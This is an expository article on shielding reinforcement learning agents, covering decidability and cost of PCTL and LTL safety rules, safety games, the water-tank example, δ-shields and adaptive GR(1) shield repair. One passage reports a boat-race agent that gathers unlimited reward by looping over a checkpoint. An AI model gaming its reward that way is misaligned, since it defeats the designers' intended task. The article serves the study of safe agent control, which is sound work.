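# Decidability of temporal-logic safety specifications over Markov decision processes, and what it means for shielding

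## What a shield has to decide

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, collects rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This process doesn't rule out harmful actions, either during training or afterwards. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a written safety rule, whatever the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on enforcing rules in ordinary reactive systems while they run.

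Designers write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold ("never", "eventually", "until"). An algorithm then takes the rule and a model of the environment and works out which actions are acceptable. For some temporal logics this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every rule and every model. Such a logic may still be useful for shielding, depending on what the shield has to decide.

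### Models, policies and shields

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available in $s$, it gives a known probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A history-dependent policy, the general case, uses everything that has happened so far to assign a probability to each available action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises.

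Fix a policy and no choices remain. What is left is a Markov chain, a purely random process. Under a memoryless policy the chain has the same states as the MDP. Under a history-dependent policy, as Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) set out in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, the states of the chain are the finite histories $\rho$, and the probability of moving on to $s'$ is

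$$P_\pi(s' \mid \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \rho)\, P(s' \mid \mathrm{last}(\rho), a).$$

There are infinitely many histories, so this chain is usually infinite even when the MDP has only four states. Much of the undecidability in this subject comes from the chain being infinite.

Shields come in two kinds. A pre-shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it preemptive) gives the agent a list of allowed actions before each decision, from which the agent picks. A post-shield (post-posed, in their terms) checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares their engineering trade-offs. Pre-shields work with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Post-shields work with almost any learning algorithm, but a carelessly designed one can slow exploration or credit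 a reward to an action that the environment never executed.

The difference between pre-shields and post-shields hardly matters for decidability, because each converts into the other. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a post-shield as a function that takes a history and the agent's choice (a distribution over actions) and returns a possibly different choice. The matching pre-shield offers exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. Conversely, a pre-shield converts into a post-shield that keeps any choice the pre-shield allows and otherwise falls back on the actions that minimise the risk.

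Current tools follow this pattern closely. The workflow in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates an MDP from a grid-world environment, computes the risk of every state-action pair, and gives the learner a true-or-false mask over its actions at each step.

All of this takes the model as given. A shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot make a vision system recognise an obstacle. Most shields also need the safety-relevant probabilities in advance, though *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that works from learned estimates and guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the rule is met. Decidability is a separate problem, which concerns what an algorithm can work out even when the model is correct.

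### A small example

Take an agent that wants to reach a goal and can either go the long way round or cut along a ledge.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| start | detour | goal, with certainty |
| start | ledge | ledge, with certainty |
| ledge | run | goal 0.9, fall 0.1 |
| ledge | crawl | goal 0.5, still on the ledge 0.49, fall 0.01 |

The states "goal" and "fall" are final. Running from the ledge ends in a fall with probability 0.1. If the agent instead crawls until it leaves the ledge, its probability $x$ of falling satisfies $x = 0.01 + 0.49x$, which gives $x = 1/51$, or about 0.0196. Crawling is therefore about one-fifth as likely as running to end in a fall, but every action on the ledge carries some risk.

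### Four questions about one model

Checking safety in this example involves four separate problems that differ a lot in difficulty.

Fixing a policy turns the Markov decision process into a Markov chain, from which we can compute the probability of falling. If the specification requires that probability to be at most 0.05, "take the ledge, then run" violates it with a probability of 0.1, while "take the ledge, then always crawl" satisfies it with 1/51. This is the simplest form of model checking, which is deciding whether a given model satisfies a given formula.

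A second question is how low and how high the probability of falling can be across all policies. From the start, the lowest is 0 (take the detour) and the highest is 0.1 (take the ledge and run). From the ledge, they are 1/51 and 0.1. If the rule were "fall with probability at most 0.1", every policy would comply and no shield would be needed. With a limit of 0.05, only some policies would comply. These minimum and maximum probabilities are routine to compute, by repeatedly updating estimates or by linear programming, and most working shields use them.

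The third question is whether a single policy makes the whole formula true. Finding the best policy for each part separately doesn't answer it. Suppose the agent must visit the ledge with probability at least 0.5, say to inspect something there, and fall with probability at most 0.005. A policy that always visits the ledge satisfies the first requirement, and one that never falls satisfies the second. No policy satisfies both, because visiting the ledge with probability 0.5 means falling with probability at least 0.5/51, about 0.0098.

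With the second limit loosened to 0.01, a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start, and crawls if it takes the ledge, satisfies both parts. No deterministic policy does, because "detour" never visits the ledge and "ledge" carries a risk of at least 0.0196. So the answer can depend on whether policies may randomise.

Policy synthesis is the problem of finding such a policy or establishing that none exists. Its difference from model checking matters most in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas set thresholds on the probabilities of runs and can be nested. Ohlmann and colleagues point out that model checking an MDP often allows a different policy for each probability operator, whereas synthesis requires one policy for the whole formula. This requirement makes PCTL synthesis undecidable, even though PCTL model checking is decidable.

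The fourth question, and the one a shield has to answer, is which actions the agent may take after each history. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) makes this precise for memoryless rules, which assign a set of allowed actions to each state. It calls a rule sound if every policy that follows it satisfies the property. With the limit at 0.05, the rule that allows both actions at the start and only "crawl" on the ledge is sound.

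It is also stricter than it needs to be. An agent that goes to the ledge, crawls once, and runs if it is still on the ledge falls with probability 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.059, which is too high. If it crawls twice before running, the probability drops to 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.059, or about 0.039. So a shield could forbid running on the first two turns on the ledge and allow it from the third, even though the state is the same each time.

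Even the sequence of states and actions may not show whether an agent keeps the rule. An agent that tosses a fair coin between "detour" and "ledge", and then runs, falls with probability 0.05, which the rule allows. An agent that always chooses the ledge and then runs breaks the rule. Both can produce the same states and actions in a single episode, so Heck and colleagues include in the history the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions, as well as the actions themselves.

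"Allowed" can also have more than one meaning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a row of states in which action A is harmless, action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the rule limits the total risk over four steps to 0.1. If an agent has taken B once without disaster, there are three ways to decide whether it may take B again. The first allows it, because choosing A from here on carries no further risk. The overview adopts this reading, but acknowledges that a shielded agent may then take B every time and break the rule, with a total risk of about 0.34. The second forbids it, because the agent has used up its allowance. This respects the limit but holds a past risk against the agent although nothing came of it. The third forbids B altogether, which works here but in other models would leave the agent with no action at all. A designer has to pick a meaning before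 any algorithm can compute which actions to allow.

### Degrees of undecidability

Computability theory treats a problem as an infinite family of instances, each with a yes-or-no answer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Computability Concepts* defines a decision procedure as an algorithm that outputs 1 for every member of a set and 0 for every nonmember. A problem is decidable if it has a decision procedure. It is semi-decidable if it has a proof procedure, a weaker kind of algorithm that outputs 1 for exactly the members but may run forever on a nonmember.

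The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program will eventually confirm a yes, but it can't confirm a no, because a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. No algorithm can confirm every no. The proof here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004). Let all programs be numbered $M_1, M_2, \ldots$. If some algorithm could confirm non-halting, there would be a program $M_d$ that halts on input $n$ exactly when $M_n$ does not halt on input $n$. Given its own number $d$ as input, $M_d$ would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so no such algorithm exists.

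Some problems are much harder than the halting problem. Stating that a program halts takes one quantifier: "there is" a number of steps after which it has stopped. Stating that it halts on every input takes two, because "for every" input "there is" such a number. Other problems need more. The arithmetical hierarchy contains every problem that can be expressed with finitely many quantifiers over the natural numbers. A highly undecidable problem lies outside this hierarchy.

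*The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic are Highly Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) proves that the problem of whether a PCTL formula is true in some Markov chain is highly undecidable. It follows that no sound and complete system of proof rules for PCTL can exist. The proof translates into PCTL a problem about a simple program with two counters that sometimes has a free choice of which instruction to execute next. The problem is whether those choices can be made, forever, so that the program returns to a marked instruction infinitely often. A yes depends on an entire infinite sequence of choices, and no general search can confirm either answer.

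These theorems rule out an algorithm that decides every instance, but they don't make any particular instance unanswerable. For example, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, nobody knew whether a program that searches for counterexamples to it would halt. His proof shows that it never does.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic example. It takes the Turing machines (the standard minimal model of a computer) with five states and two symbols, narrows them to 181,385,789 that needed attention, and determines whether each one halts on a blank tape. A proof assistant checked the result. The collaboration developed many methods that each worked for some family of machines, but 13 machines still needed individual proofs. Nearly all the general methods look for a set that includes every configuration the machine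 visits, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A classical shield relies on the same kind of set, made up of states from which the agent can always move to another state in the set.

How much comfort is this? Some, I'd-be-surprised-otherwise optimism aside: five-state machines are tiny, and the effort took a large collaboration years.

Blanchard and colleagues note that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle every case for machines with 748 states. A proof may settle a particular case, but this is not guaranteed.

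Undecidability is also always a property of a logic combined with a class of models and a class of policies. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais and Busatto-Gaston, 2022) studies formulas that enforce a short-range condition at every point of a run. Policy synthesis for these formulas is decidable if policies must be deterministic and undecidable if they may randomise. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) gives an algorithm for PCTL\*, a richer logic than PCTL, that always terminates if the designer limits the policy's memory in advance. Without that limit, the problem is highly undecidable. Finding a policy can also become undecidable when the agent observes only part of the state. The theorem of Chodil and Kučera ranges over every possible Markov chain, whereas someone building a shield has one particular MDP.

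### The case for requiring a decision procedure

The argument against undecidable logics is still serious, and it starts from the fact that a shield has to answer before each action. Alshiekh and colleagues require a correct shield to offer at least one action at every step, so a shield that gives no answer is incorrect.

A shield may miss its deadline even when the problem it has to solve is decidable. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute risks a fixed number of steps ahead while the agent is on its way to its next decision. They cannot give a worst-case computation time, so they recommend the method only where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. If the problem is only semi-decidable, the agent may wait forever. For example, a procedure may confirm safe actions but run forever on unsafe ones. While it is running, there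 is no way to tell whether the action is unsafe or the procedure needs more time to confirm that it is safe.

A timeout does not fix this, because any timeout the designer can compute will cut off some correct yes answers. If we could compute, for each instance, a time by which any yes must arrive, we could decide the problem by waiting that long and then answering no, but no decision procedure exists. If the shield allows the action when time runs out, it gives up the safety guarantee. If it blocks the action, it keeps unsafe actions out but may block every action the agent has.

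Building the shield before deployment does not avoid undecidability either. A shield that guarantees the rule exists exactly when some policy satisfies the rule. Combining such a shield with any agent, even one that acts at random, produces a satisfying policy. Conversely, any satisfying policy can serve as a crude shield that always replaces the agent's actions with the policy's. An algorithm that always either built a shield or correctly reported that none was possible would therefore decide policy synthesis, so no such algorithm exists where synthesis is undecidable.

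Any sound procedure that always stops must leave infinitely many instances of an undecidable problem unanswered, though they may still be rare. If it left only finitely many, a programmer could add their answers as a list, and the resulting procedure would decide the problem. Running the original procedure on an instance shows whether it can answer that instance, but if it can't, the run doesn't reveal the right answer.

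One way around undecidability is to restrict the logic, giving up some formulas so that an algorithm can decide the rest. Ohlmann and colleagues do this with a fragment of PCTL that still allows nested thresholds. Another way is to restrict the models or the policies, for instance by fixing in advance how much a policy can remember.

The last option is to keep the undecidable problem and accept "don't know" as an answer. Research on program termination took this approach. *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011) discusses the argument of Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko that proving termination is "not always impossible", even though the halting problem is undecidable. A shield that answers "don't know" also needs a fallback action. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces any action it has not verified with one from a controller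 already proved safe. In the example above, "detour" could serve as that fallback at the start. Once the agent is on the ledge, the best fallback is to crawl, which still ends in a fall about one time in fifty.

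## Safety formulas in linear temporal logic

Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe single runs of a system. For safety formulas, an algorithm can decide whether a shield exists and which actions the shield should allow after each history, but the difficulty is the amount of computation this takes.

### Operators and bad prefixes

LTL formulas combine propositions, such as "fall" for being in the state "fall", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators.

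| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X goal: the agent is at the goal one step from now |
| G φ | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬fall: the agent never falls |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F goal: the agent reaches the goal sooner or later |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then | ¬ledge U goal: the agent reaches the goal and avoids the ledge until then |

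Operators can be nested. For example, G(ledge → X ¬ledge) means that the agent never spends two steps in a row on the ledge. Runs are infinite, so an agent that reaches "goal" or "fall" stays there forever.

*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix of a formula as a finite start of a run whose every continuation violates the formula. A formula is a safety formula if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. G ¬fall is a safety formula because any run that violates it reaches "fall" after finitely many steps. F goal is not a safety formula, because an agent that has crawled on the ledge a thousand times may still reach the goal on the next step, so no finite start of a run is a bad prefix.

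A designer can often recognise a safety formula from its syntax. A formula is a safety formula if negation applies only to propositions and the only temporal operators are X and G. Some safety formulas don't fit this pattern, but an algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a safety formula. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory.

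### From formula to allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues' construction takes a safety formula and a rough model of the environment and computes which actions are allowed in each situation.

The first step is to turn the formula into a deterministic automaton, which has finitely many states and reads the run one step at a time. The automaton moves to an error state if the run violates the formula and otherwise stays among its safe states. For G ¬fall, one safe state and one error state are enough. A rule that depends on earlier events needs more states to keep track of them.

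The designer also supplies an abstraction of the MDP, a second automaton that accepts every sequence of actions and observations the MDP can produce. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and may leave out any feature of the environment that is irrelevant to the rule. It can be finite even when the MDP is infinite.

Next, the algorithm forms the product of the two automata, whose states pair a state of the first with a state of the second. On this product it sets up a safety game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks among the outcomes the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the play never reaches an error state of the formula's automaton. Because the algorithm treats the environment as an opponent, the resulting shield guarantees safety whatever outcomes the environment picks.

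The algorithm then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid an error forever. In the lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan describe the computation as repeated deletion. Start with all the safe states, $W_0$. In each round, keep a state only if it has some action whose every possible outcome is still in the set:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{for some action } a,\ \text{every possible outcome of } a \text{ in } s \text{ lies in } W_i \,\}.$$

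Each round either deletes a state or changes nothing, so the process must stop, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$. In any state of $W$, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$.

### The ledge again

Now let the rule for the ledge example be G ¬fall. Its automaton has one safe state, so the game's states are in effect the four states of the MDP.

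| Round | States still in the set | What drops out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start, ledge, goal | "fall" is an error state |
| 1 | start, goal | "ledge": both "run" and "crawl" can end in "fall" |
| 2 | start, goal | nothing, so the process stops |

At the start, "ledge" leads out of the winning region and "detour" does not. The shield allows only "detour".

The result would be the same if crawling ended in a fall one time in a billion, because the abstraction records only whether a fall is possible. If crawling carried no risk, "ledge" would stay in the winning region and the shield would allow the agent to go there and crawl. If the agent began on the ledge and crawling were risky, the initial state would lie outside the winning region and the algorithm would report that no shield exists. A designer who can tolerate a small risk needs a specification with a probability threshold.

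### Planning ahead in the water tank

The ledge example is too simple to need any memory. The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out whether it is open or not. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. One part of the formula is

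$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big),$$

which means that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more seconds.

The automaton for the formula has six safe states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water level. Their product, with one error state and another state for behaviour that contradicts the abstraction, has 602 states.

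Solving this game yields limits that are not in the formula and that determine how early the agent must act to prevent a violation. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level is back to 4 litres.

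### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

Safety follows by induction. Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, because computing the region removes states without one. Every outcome of an allowed action is also in the region, which contains no error states. So if play starts in the winning region and the abstraction is correct, the agent always has an allowed action and the formula's automaton never reaches an error state.

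The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that no other shield that guarantees the rule allows more. If it blocks an action, that action can lead to a state outside the winning region, which dropped out in some round. From that state, every action can lead to a state that dropped out in an earlier round, and so on back to an error state. So whatever the agent does after the blocked action, some finite chain of events ends in a violation and has a probability above zero in the MDP. On the ledge, for instance, every policy has a risk of at least 1/51. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that satisfies the rule with certainty.

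Both arguments depend on the abstraction. If the designer's abstraction wrongly allowed the detour to end on the ledge, "start" would drop out too and no shield would exist, even though the real MDP has a safe action.

An abstraction that leaves out something the environment can do is worse. Once the environment does it, the game counts as won and the shield stops restricting the agent, so the protection lapses just when the model turns out to be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues defend this by arguing that the agent only has to play correctly in environments that fit the abstraction. Alechina and Logan call the choice debatable.

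### What happened in the experiments

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues reported tests of post-shields in five small environments on a desktop computer.

| Environment | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid, regions to visit in order | don't crash into walls | under 2 seconds | no episodes with negative reward, and a tendency to learn faster |
| 15×9 grid with a moving obstacle | don't crash into walls or the obstacle | under 2 seconds | one shielded version found the best path, the others settled for a worse one |
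| Car circling a block, 480×480 pixels | don't crash into walls | 2 seconds | no crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 second | the best policy, reached much sooner than without a shield |
| Pac-Man-like maze, 18×5 | don't collide with the ghost | under 7 seconds | maze cleared from the first episode onwards |

In the second grid, the way the shield was connected to the learner affected which path the agent found. The agent submitted either one action or a ranking of three, from which the shield executed the first safe one. The experimenters either penalised the agent for unsafe proposals or did not. All the versions were equally safe, but only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

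An extended version of the paper adds the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of divers. Alshiekh and colleagues found that the shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's score. Seaquest is better evidence than the grid examples that the method can scale, because the shield's size depended on a few safety-relevant quantities rather than on the millions of possible screens. But someone still had to identify those quantities and read them from the emulator.

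In a more recent test, a delivery drone shared a grid with a second drone. The shield was designed as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision. In the results that Alechina and Logan reproduce from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, after causing many in training.

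### What the construction costs

When the algorithm removes a state from the game, it also removes every action that might lead to that state, and then any state left with no actions. It handles each transition only once, so its running time is linear in the size of the game.

The automaton takes the most computation, because in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length $n$ of the formula, on the order of $2^{2^n}$. It can get this large because the shield runs alongside the agent and has to track the state of the rule without guessing what comes next. Kupferman and Vardi show that for naturally written safety formulas, an automaton that may guess needs only exponentially many states and is enough to check a finished system for violations. An automaton that can't guess has to track the set of all guesses that might still be right, which adds the second exponential.

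A made-up example shows that the blow-up can be real. Visitors type in codes of $n$ bits, one bit per step. At some point the agent may issue one code of its own, and it must never issue a code that a visitor has already used. If "entry" marks the step before a visitor's code, "issue" marks the step before the agent's, and "one" means that the current bit is 1, the rule is

$$G\Big(\text{entry} \rightarrow \bigvee_{i=1}^{n} \big[(X^i\,\text{one} \wedge G(\text{issue} \rightarrow X^i\,\neg\text{one})) \vee (X^i\,\neg\text{one} \wedge G(\text{issue} \rightarrow X^i\,\text{one}))\big]\Big),$$

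where $X^i$ stands for $i$ copies of X. In words, each visitor's code differs from the agent's in at least one position. The formula uses only X and G, and its length grows with the square of $n$. But a maximally permissive shield has to keep track of exactly which codes visitors have used. There are $2^n$ codes and so $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of used codes, each of which needs its own state. Codes of 5 bits already give about 4.3 billion states, and codes of 8 bits give about $10^{77}$.

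Checking an MDP against LTL formulas in general is just as hard. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, give an algorithm that decides whether a formula holds with probability 1 under every policy. It takes time quadratic in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also prove that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid that growth on every formula. For a Markov chain, which has no choices to make, the problem is only PSPACE-complete.

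Deciding whether some policy satisfies an LTL formula with at least a given probability is hard mainly because of the choices in the MDP, and the probabilities contribute little. Kini and Viswanathan (2017), in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, find that the problem is just as hard when the given probability is exactly 1. Removing operators from the logic lowers the complexity only if the designer removes many of them. With Boolean combinations of formulas built from "eventually" and "and", the problem is PSPACE-complete. Allowing "or" and "always" inside those formulas as well raises the complexity back to doubly exponential, even without "next" and "until".

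So a decidable logic can still be impractical. A designer can't use an algorithm that takes $10^{77}$ steps, even if it is certain to stop. The experiments avoided this problem because their formulas were short and simple. For a rule of the form "this must never be the case", the automaton has one safe state and the shield is no larger than the abstraction. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis likewise note that in verification generally, programs tend to be large and specifications short. The problem remains decidable but becomes impractical when a rule depends on a lot of history, as the rule about codes does.

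### Writing the rule as conditions on the past

One way to cut the cost is to change the language. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, attach to each action a formula about the history so far, and allow the action exactly when its formula is true. The formulas use pure-past LTL, whose basic temporal operators are "yesterday" (Y φ: φ held at the previous step) and "since" (φ S ψ: ψ held at some point, and φ has held ever since). For the water tank, the condition for opening the valve is

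$$\text{level} \le 93 \;\wedge\; (\text{close} \rightarrow Y\,\text{close} \wedge YY\,\text{close}).$$

Formulas like this take little computation to evaluate, however long the history. Whether "φ since ψ" is true now depends only on whether φ and ψ are true now and whether "φ since ψ" was true one step ago. So the mask stores one true-or-false value for each part of each formula and updates them all at every step. With $m$ parts there are at most $2^m$ combinations of values, a single exponential in $m$.

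This method doesn't plan ahead for the designer. The safety game computed the limit of 93 in the condition above, but here a person has to work it out and write it down, and nothing in the method checks that it is right. On the ledge, a designer might sensibly forbid "run" and "crawl" because both can end in a fall, but an agent already there would then have no permitted action. The correct mask forbids "ledge" at the start, a restriction that the safety game computes automatically. Varricchione and colleagues assume that the mask always leaves at least one action.

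They do prove that a mask can restrict actions in every way that a shield can, given the same information. But the proof derives the conditions from a finished shield, so it doesn't help a designer who is trying to avoid building one. The translation can also be very large, as Alechina (2023) warns in slides for a talk on the method. A mask with $m$ parts can distinguish at most $2^m$ situations, and the rule about codes has $2^{2^n}$ of them, so an equivalent mask needs at least $2^n$ parts.

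In experiments by Varricchione and colleagues, a robot on a 5×5 grid served drinks and snacks to four party guests, some of them children who must not be given alcohol. An agent that only received extra reward for obeying the rules broke them a median of 164.5 times, while the masked agent could not break them and learned the task faster.

The other test was a boat race in which an agent can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. An ordinary learner did this and made no net progress, whereas the masked agent learned to complete laps. The mask allowed each movement only after certain checkpoints, which comes close to telling the agent which way to go around the course. This is fine as engineering, but it shows that the designer may have to know much of the solution beforehand.

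### GR(1) and repairing a shield in use

Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), keeps the game and restricts the shape of the formula. A GR(1) specification has the form

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge G\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF\,J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge G\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF\,J^s_j\Big).$$

The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the system guarantees if those assumptions hold. Each side has an initial condition θ, a rule ρ about what may happen from one step to the next, and goals J that must come true infinitely often. The goals are not safety properties, because no finite run can violate them.

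GR(1) synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of game states, whereas synthesis for full LTL takes doubly exponential time. The number of states can still double with each Boolean variable the designer adds. Rules that depend on more of the history must also be written in GR(1) form, which usually means adding variables to record the past.

*Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the lower computational complexity to rebuild shields during deployment. When a monitor detects an event that contradicts the assumptions, a learning program weakens them until they fit what happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If it can't, the program weakens the guarantees as well, and the tool builds a new shield.

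The main test case is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they sometimes do, and no controller can then obey both rules. The repair drops the assumption and limits the first rule to times when there is no methane.

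| Controller | Average reward in deployment | Episodes that kept the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1018 | 100% |

The agent lost little reward under the adaptive shield compared with the fixed one, but the adaptive shield's perfect score measures compliance with the weakened rules. The repair also required dropping one of the two original guarantees, and the choice to keep the methane rule depended on a human judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood.

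In a second test, on a modified version of Seaquest, oxygen began to run out twice as fast partway through each dive. The original shield failed in every episode, and the adaptive one never let the oxygen run out. A shield built for the faster rate from the beginning was equally safe, so adaptation helps only with changes that the designer did not foresee.

The shield of Georgescu and colleagues gives weaker protection to goals that must come true again and again. It blocks any action that would put such a goal out of reach but never forces the agent to pursue it, so the agent can follow the rules and still put the goal off forever. The assumptions have a similar weakness. Guaranteeing that high water always recedes eventually requires assuming that the methane keeps clearing for at least two steps at a time. No finite stretch of methane disproves this assumption, just as no finite amount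 of crawling disproves F goal, so the monitor can only warn the engineers that the methane has lasted suspiciously long.

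## Limits on the probability of reaching a bad state

The shield for G ¬fall kept the agent off the ledge altogether. A designer can instead require only that the probability of ever reaching a bad state be at most some limit, such as 0.05. An algorithm can easily decide whether any policy meets the limit. Choosing which actions a shield should then allow is much harder, though not because of computability.

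### Computing the lowest possible risk

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from $s$. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which the agent can avoid bad states with certainty. In every other state,

$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Model checkers solve these equations by value iteration or linear programming (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, 2020).

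Value iteration starts with 0 for every state that isn't bad and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. On the ledge, running gives 0.1 and crawling gives $0.01 + 0.49\,V(\text{ledge})$, so the estimates are 0.01, 0.0149, 0.0173, 0.0185 and so on. The $n$-th estimate is the lowest probability of falling within $n$ steps. Each round roughly halves the remaining error, but the estimates never reach the true value.

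Linear programming finds that value exactly by maximizing $V(\text{ledge})$ subject to $V(\text{ledge}) \le 0.1$ and $V(\text{ledge}) \le 0.01 + 0.49\,V(\text{ledge})$. The second condition is tighter and gives 0.01/0.51 = 1/51, the risk of always crawling. Linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

Some policy meets the limit if and only if $V$ at the initial state is at most the limit. The same method handles any LTL safety formula by working on the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton, with the automaton's error states as the bad states.

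### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen and colleagues build a shield directly from these numbers. Write $V(s,a)$ for the lowest possible risk once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. Their δ-shield allows $a$ when

$$\delta \cdot V(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at δ = 1 it leaves only the safest actions. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

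On the ledge, running is about five times as risky as crawling, so the shield allows running only if δ is at most 0.196. At the start, the detour has no risk, so the condition for taking the ledge becomes $\delta/51 \le 0$, which fails for any δ above 0. The same happens wherever a risk-free action exists, so in those states this shield is as strict as a classical one.

As with the abstractions for the safety game, Jansen and colleagues omit from the model everything that affects only the reward, such as which passengers a taxi still has to pick up. Tracking them could double the number of states with each additional pick-up point. In their experiments, the model for the shield was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. They tested the shield on Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. Shielded agents committed fewer violations and needed orders of magnitude fewer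 episodes to learn.

The δ-shield doesn't limit the total risk. An example from Heck and colleagues shows why. A task has three stages. In each of the first two, the agent can be careful, which is harmless, or hasty, which ends in disaster with probability 0.1. The third stage ends in disaster with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does.

| Hasty stages | Total risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| one | 0.19 |
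| two | 0.271 |

With a limit of 0.2, the agent may be hasty once but not twice. (Heck and colleagues introduce the example with a limit of 0.1, which would rule out even one hasty stage, but their worked version uses 0.2.) At both stages the δ-shield compares the same two numbers, 0.19 for being hasty and 0.1 for being careful. If δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, the shield allows haste at both stages and the agent can exceed the limit. If δ is higher, the shield allows haste at neither stage, so no value of δ lets the agent be hasty once but not twice.

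A shield with memory can get this right by allowing haste in the second stage only if the agent was careful in the first.

### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't always enough, using a five-state MDP in which the limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.5. From the initial state, the agent moves left or right at random, with probability 0.5 each. On either side, it chooses between a safe action, which leads to a good final state, and a risky one, which always leads to the bad state.

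| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of reaching the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

A shield that never interferes with a policy that meets the limit has to allow the risky action on the left, because the first policy in the table takes it, and the risky action on the right, because the second policy takes it. But then it also lets the third policy through unchanged, and that policy always ends in the bad state. Once the agent has gone left, the shield cannot tell from the history what the agent would have done on the right.

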